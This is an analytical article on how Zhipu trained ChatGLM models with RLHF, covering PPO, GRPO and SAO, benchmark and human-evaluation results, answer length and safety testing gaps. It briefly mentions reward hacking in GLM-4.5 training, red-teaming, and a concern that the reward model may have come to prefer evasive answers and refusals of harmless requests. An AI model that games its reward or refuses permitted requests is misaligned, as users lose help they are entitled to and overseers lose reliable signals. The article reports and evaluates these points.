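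This shaped how the team divided the model among its chips. Large-scale training usually combines three methods. Data parallelism gives different examples to different copies of the model. Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer across several chips. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, and data passes through them in sequence.

A pipeline works well when the text already exists. The chips can process all the tokens of an answer together, and the next batch follows close behind, so the stages stay busy. But when generating text, the model must finish one token before it can start the next. In a four-stage pipeline with a single batch, the first stage processes a token and then waits for the other three before it can begin the following one. Each stage is idle three-quarters of the time, over hundreds or thousands of tokens.

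The team therefore dropped pipeline parallelism for PPO and used the other two methods. It kept all three for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which need no generation during training. It also considered public PPO software that shards the weights across chips, but judged the communication between chips too slow for training all the weights of a large model.

A PPO run on the 32B model took two to three days on 8 to 16 servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 chips, or roughly 3,000 to 9,000 GPU-hours. The policy and critic both trained for about 600 to 800 iterations at a learning rate of 0.000001. To keep the answers varied, the team sampled each token from the most likely options, which together made up 90% of the probability.

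The paper leaves out several important settings needed to reproduce the work. It doesn't give K or the variance margin for the prompt filter. It uses β for both the KL penalty and the weight of the supervised loss, without giving a value for either. The abstract also mentions "model parallelism with fused gradient-descent", but the paper never explains the phrase. The closest it comes is a remark that PPO combines gradient descent with generation.

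Generation was still a bottleneck when Zhipu trained GLM-4.5. By then the company had built slime, an open-source system for reinforcement learning with separate modules for generating answers and updating weights, connected by a shared data store. Slime saves time partly by generating answers with 8-bit numbers, while training uses more precise 16-bit ones. For reasoning and general conversation, the two modules take turns on the same chips. For agent tasks, which can vary greatly in length, slime runs them on separate chips so that updates don't have to wait for the slowest task.

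The drawback is that the policy may change partway through an answer, so the model learns from text that older versions of it wrote. When training GLM-5, Zhipu discarded answers begun too many versions earlier and ignored tokens whose probability had changed too much since the model generated them.

### From one reference to a group, and back to a critic

GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 used versions of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. This average replaced both the reference response and the critic. For reasoning tasks, GLM-5 used groups of 32 answers and also divided the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

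The group average is a much steadier baseline than a single reference. By the same arithmetic as before, comparing an answer with the average of 31 others gives an average squared reward of about 1.03s², versus 2s² with one reference. The group also comes from the current policy, so it doesn't become outdated. Removing the critic saves the memory needed for a second trained network. But GRPO needs many answers per prompt, and a group whose answers all earn the same reward provides no learning signal, so the choice of prompts matters a lot.

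Sampling answers in groups works badly for long agent tasks, because training can't use any answer until the slowest one in its group has finished. In July 2026 Zhenyu Hou, who led the ChatGLM work, and a different team proposed an alternative in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026). Their method, SAO, goes back to one answer per prompt and a learned critic. It updates the critic twice for every policy update, so that the critic's predictions keep up with the policy. It also freezes the critic's attention layers, which had made its training unstable, and trains the critic much more before reinforcement learning begins.

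They tested SAO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, using four sets of mathematics problems and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. The table includes the two mathematics sets on which they compared all the versions listed:

| Training method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 93.5% | 70.8% | 27.0% |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% | 29.8% |
| SAO, critic updated once per policy update | 95.0% | 69.8% | not given |
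| One answer per prompt, average of recent rewards as baseline | 79.8% | 55.3% | not given |

The GRPO model in the table had the same protection against outdated tokens as SAO. Without it, GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps. The last row shows that training on one answer per prompt works poorly without the critic, when the baseline is just the average of the last eight rewards for that prompt. Zhipu later used SAO for the agent training of GLM-5.2.

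None of these tests involved human preferences. The closest was a simulated writing task in which another Zhipu model, GLM-4.7, gave each answer a yes-or-no verdict. It rewarded good answers in a particular style, and the preferred style changed during training. SAO adapted faster than a version that used an average of recent rewards, but the task included no comparison with GRPO. Hou and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to RLHF outside agent tasks.

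## What the pipeline gained and what was not tested

### Scores from an AI judge

Hou and colleagues first measured the effect of RLHF with AlignBench, a test of 683 open-ended questions in Chinese. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10, using a reference answer and a list of criteria. The 32B model scored 6.37 overall after supervised fine-tuning alone, 6.68 with DPO and 6.75 with PPO. The 6B model scored 4.58, 4.80 and 4.90, respectively.

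These gains are modest. GLM-4, the flagship model Zhipu released in January 2024, scored 7.75 on the same test, so PPO closed a little over a quarter of the gap between the 32B SFT model and GLM-4.

The table shows each SFT model's score and how much DPO and PPO changed it.

| Category | 32B SFT | DPO | PPO | 6B SFT | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional knowledge | 7.47 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 4.80 | +0.84 | +1.13 |
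| Advanced Chinese | 6.62 | −0.21 | +0.35 | 5.17 | −0.57 | −0.09 |
| Fundamental language | 6.53 | +0.34 | +0.53 | 5.21 | −0.27 | +0.07 |
| Mathematics | 5.87 | +0.25 | −0.02 | 2.71 | +0.70 | +0.86 |
| Writing | 7.45 | +0.52 | +0.47 | 6.72 | +0.13 | +0.41 |
| Open questions | 7.13 | +1.21 | +1.05 | 6.55 | +0.74 | +0.29 |
| Role-play | 7.38 | +0.79 | +0.58 | 6.34 | +0.32 | −0.18 |
| Logic | 5.42 | +0.18 | +0.60 | 4.02 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
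| Overall | 6.37 | +0.31 | +0.38 | 4.58 | +0.22 | +0.32 |

Hou and colleagues concluded from the 32B results that their reward model suits creative tasks and is weak on mathematics and logic, because human preferences lean towards style and formatting. The table only partly supports this. Mathematics stayed flat under PPO, but logic rose by 0.60, more than writing or role-play. In the 6B model, mathematics had one of the largest gains and role-play got worse.

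This matters more than it seems to because the overall score is the average of two averages, one for mathematics and logic and one for the other six categories. Mathematics and logic therefore count for a quarter each, and every other category for a twelfth. Logic accounted for about 0.15 of the 32B model's 0.38-point gain from PPO, nearly as much as writing, open questions and role-play combined. For the 6B model, about two-thirds of the PPO gain came from mathematics.

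Some of these differences are probably noise. The categories average about 85 questions each, and the team generated one answer per question, always taking the most probable token. This removes sampling randomness, but the scores still depend on which questions are in the test. If the change in score on a single question has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the standard error is about 0.27 for the average change in a category and about 0.11 for the overall change. On those assumptions, the 0.38-point gain is unlikely to be chance, but the fall of 0.20 in professional knowledge could easily be. So could PPO's lead of 0.07 over DPO, which Hou and colleagues describe as "a slight edge". DPO scored higher in four of the eight categories, and would have scored higher overall if the two had tied on logic.

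The scores also depend on the quality of the reference answers. *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the company's report on GLM-4, used a revised AlignBench with better references, particularly for questions that require knowledge. Almost every model scored lower on it than on the original. The report also lists AlignBench among the benchmarks its own team developed, so it was not an outside test.

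### What human judges preferred

For the human evaluation, the team collected 400 Chinese instructions, 50 in each of eight areas. Two annotators compared the answers of the 32B SFT and PPO models to each instruction. The team set a low bar for declaring a tie so that a win would mean a clear advantage. PPO won 30% of the comparisons, the SFT model won 15%, and 55% were ties.

The abstract describes this as "15% more wins", which means 15 percentage points. In relative terms, PPO won twice as often as it lost. Both descriptions leave out the most common result, a tie, in which the annotators saw no clear difference.

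The published shares for the eight areas are all even percentages. That is what one verdict per prompt would produce, since each of 50 prompts is worth 2%. If the team had counted both annotators' verdicts separately, some odd percentages would almost certainly have appeared. On this reading, the shares correspond to the following numbers of prompts:

| Area | PPO better | Tie | SFT better |
|---|---|---|---|
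| Creative writing | 20 | 26 | 4 |
| Role-play | 21 | 21 | 8 |
| Knowledge | 18 | 25 | 7 |
| Programming | 11 | 36 | 3 |
| Semantic extraction | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| Multilingual | 16 | 22 | 12 |
| Logic | 10 | 32 | 8 |
| Mathematics | 8 | 35 | 7 |
| All | 119 | 222 | 59 |

If the two models were equally good, a split as uneven as 119 to 59 would occur about once in 100,000 trials, so the annotators did prefer the PPO model overall. The results for individual areas are much less certain. The 20 to 4 lead in creative writing is convincing, since a split that uneven would happen by chance about once in 650 trials. The leads in role-play and knowledge are suggestive, but one or two leads of that size among eight areas are weaker evidence than they would be alone. The 8 to 7 score in mathematics is not evidence that either model is better.

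The programming result surprised the team, because in their experience the reward model had difficulty finding errors in code. They explained that most of the programming prompts asked for practical guidance, such as how to set up the Anaconda software on Linux. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether RLHF made the model better at writing programs.

Semantic extraction is the area closest to the JSON problem the team found after RLHF, because they say extraction depends on valid JSON. PPO won on 15 of the 50 prompts and lost on 10. These results show no sign of a general collapse, but 50 prompts are too few to detect a fault that appears in one answer in a hundred.

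The human and automatic results agree on writing, role-play and mathematics but differ on logic and knowledge, although Hou and colleagues say that they agree. GPT-4's scores showed a large improvement in logic, while people saw almost none (10 to 8). Its scores for the PPO model fell on professional knowledge, while people preferred that model's answers on knowledge questions. The two tests used different questions, which may explain the differences.

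It isn't clear how the team combined the two evaluators' verdicts on each prompt. If they recorded disagreements as ties, the 222 ties include both prompts where the evaluators judged the answers equal and prompts where one preferred PPO and the other SFT. Equal answers suggest that training changed little, while a split suggests that it changed the answers in ways people value differently. Hou and colleagues also don't say whether they hid which model wrote which answer or shuffled the order. *GLM-4.5* reports a later comparison of 660 prompts in which the answers were shuffled and a single evaluator judged each batch. Using one evaluator kept the standard consistent but made the results depend on that person's taste.

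### How much of the gain was length?

AI judges tend to prefer longer answers, so Hou and colleagues measured the average length of their models' answers in tokens:

| Model | 6B | Change | 32B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 255.3 | | 305.6 | |
| DPO | 427.5 | +67% | 410.9 | +34% |
| PPO | 237.4 | −7% | 379.6 | +24% |

The percentages here come from the token counts. The paper prints 32.6% and 22.9% for the 32B model, which would fit an SFT average of about 309 or 310 tokens instead of the 305.6 shown. That error is small, but the paper makes a more important one when it states that all the trained models wrote longer answers than the SFT model, because the 6B PPO model wrote shorter ones.

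This exception is the best evidence in the paper that RLHF did more than lengthen answers. The 6B PPO model gained 0.32 points on AlignBench while its answers became 7% shorter, and it scored slightly higher than the DPO model, whose answers were 80% longer. A judge that rewarded only length would have scored the DPO model higher.

Length may still have affected some scores. The judge's own taste can influence its scores more in writing, open questions and role-play than in mathematics, where it can check the result against the reference. DPO produced longer answers than PPO at both model sizes, and it scored higher in five of the six comparisons in those three categories. With PPO, the 6B model's role-play score even fell. This doesn't prove that length was the cause, because DPO and PPO differ in other ways, but Hou and colleagues also accept that longer answers may explain part of the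 gain in creative writing.

The human evaluation doesn't show how much answer length affected the 32B model's win rate. People also tend to favour longer answers, and the 32B PPO answers were about a quarter longer than the SFT ones. Reporting the win rate only for pairs of similar length would have helped, as would comparing the two models under the same word limit.

Zhipu has since checked at least one of its AI judges against human experts. For *GLM-5*, an AI agent tested whether websites met 130 listed requirements, and its verdicts matched the experts' 94% of the time. Most of the disagreements were about subjective visual quality rather than whether a function worked. That is a reason for caution about AlignBench, because many of its questions call for subjective judgments. Hou and colleagues didn't report a similar check of GPT-4's scores for ChatGLM.

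### Would more of the same help?

In December 2024, largely the same team published *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), a study of how adding computing power affects RLHF. They trained more than 20 models, with policies and reward models of 9, 32 and about 200 billion parameters. The reward models learned from human preferences for chat and from right-or-wrong labels for mathematics and code.

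One way to use more compute during training is to sample more answers per prompt. The table gives the average score of a 9-billion-parameter policy on five tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. The SFT model averaged 50.7.

| Reward model | Answers per prompt | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 4 | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| 9B | 16 | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| 32B | 4 | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| 32B | 16 | 53.6 | 53.9 |

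With the larger reward model, generating four times as many answers raised the PPO score by only 0.1 points. Because generation takes most of PPO's compute, the study recommends only about 4 or 8 answers per prompt. PPO and GRPO performed about equally well, although GRPO moved the policy further from the SFT model and lengthened answers more. PPO tended to reduce the model's general knowledge slightly. With the 32B reward model and 16 answers per prompt, the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 71.4 to 69.4.

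More training prompts did not help much either. The team collected over 200,000 and tracked the policy as it trained on them. The reward kept climbing steadily, but scores in mathematics and programming rose quickly at first and then almost stopped improving.

A larger reward model helped with reasoning but not clearly with chat. On a version of AlignBench without the mathematics and Chinese reasoning questions, policies trained with the 9B reward model did better than those trained with the 32B one. Sampling 16 answers per prompt also lowered the AlignBench score markedly. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model may have fitted the noise in the human labels. This is plausible and fits the small gain in accuracy between the two ChatGLM reward models, but they didn't test it, for example by cleaning the labels and retraining.

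The gains also shrank as the policy grew. With a 32B reward model, the average improvement on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4 points for a 9B policy to 1.9 for a 200B one. A 32B reward model may be too small to detect what would make a much larger model's answers better, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the team saw the same downward trend with a 200B reward model. Larger models also start with higher scores and so have less room to improve, and the comparison doesn't correct for this.

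When the team sampled many answers from a model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, results improved considerably more than they did after PPO with the same number of samples. So the reward model could identify better answers that training failed to make the policy produce reliably. This suggests that the optimisation method was part of the problem, along with errors in the reward.

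Improving the reward model's data was more promising. In a mathematics experiment, adding new questions improved the reward model more than adding further solutions to the same questions. Labelling each step of a solution instead of only the final answer also helped in mathematics, but it did not consistently help with science questions or programming.

Most of this evidence concerns reasoning, so a chatbot developer can't use it to predict how far human preference training will scale. Only the AlignBench results directly concern ordinary chat, and they are if anything more discouraging than the rest. They also come from training with a particular kind of reward. When Zhipu later trained models to follow detailed instructions, it combined fixed rules with a reward model and an AI critic. According to *GLM-4.5*, performance on a separate test rose along with the reward, with no clear sign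 of reward hacking for roughly the first 1,000 steps.

### Safety: a criterion without a test

Annotators considered safety in every comparison for the reward model, and Hou and colleagues write that RLHF led to "more helpful, safe, and aligned responses". Their results support only the claim about helpfulness. None of the eight AlignBench categories or the eight areas in the human evaluation is about safety.

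A basic test would have given the SFT and PPO models a set of harmful requests and counted how often each complied. It would also have needed to count how often each refused harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a model can look safer just by refusing more. RLHF could have raised or lowered either rate. Refusals of harmless requests are a particular concern here because the guideline on controversial content may have taught the reward model to prefer evasive answers.

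Two months later, Zeng and colleagues gave a fuller account of safety for GLM-4. Zhipu removed blacklisted web pages and text containing sensitive keywords before pretraining, and it checked each example used for alignment. A red team repeatedly tried to provoke unsafe answers from the model. Human annotators improved the harmful answers, and Zhipu used the corrected versions for further training.

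Zhipu tested GLM-4 with SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions in seven categories. GLM-4 scored 87.2, compared with 87.5 for Claude 3 Opus and 89.7 for an older version of GPT-4. Its weakest category was unfairness and bias, at 66.0. Zhipu used a Chinese version of the test without highly sensitive questions, because some companies' model filters tend to block them. This made the comparison fairer but left out topics on which the models' behaviour may differ most.

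A multiple-choice test is also a limited measure of safety, because it only tests whether a model can recognise the safe option in a list. A model that does this well might still write out dangerous instructions when asked, especially if the user disguises the request. Zhipu also tested only the finished GLM-4, so the score doesn't isolate what RLHF contributed.

Safety was still a labelling criterion in *GLM-4.5*. The model scored 89.9 on SafetyBench, close to GPT-4.1 at 89.7 and the Chinese model Kimi K2 at 90.5, and well above DeepSeek-R1 at 83.5. Unfairness and bias was still its weakest category, at 77.4.

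*GLM-5* covers safety much less. It divides the goals of general reinforcement learning into basic correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on specific tasks. It names no safety goal and contains no safety evaluation, though Zhipu may well have done such work without publishing it. The report presents a rise from 23.5 to 43.2 on CyberGym, a test based on real software vulnerabilities, as a gain in coding ability. That gain also makes it more important to know how the model responds to someone who wants to attack a system.

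### The missing facts about the annotators

The pipeline depends on human judgment, but Hou and colleagues don't report how many annotators they used, how they trained them, or how often two annotators agreed. They also don't say whether the people who labelled the training data took part in the final evaluation. If they did, the PPO model's advantage may partly reflect that group's tastes, which other users might not share.

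Zeng and colleagues report that the developers themselves wrote most of the training examples for the first ChatGLM models. For later models, Zhipu combined its own annotation with data bought from other companies. Annotators scored answers on several qualities, including safety, factuality, relevance and helpfulness. Separate scores can show when safety and helpfulness conflict, which a single overall preference cannot.

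Agreement between annotators is the most useful of the missing figures. It would put the reward model's 65% accuracy in context and show how many of the 222 ties were really disagreements. Two people judged every prompt in the human evaluation, so the team already had the data to calculate agreement.
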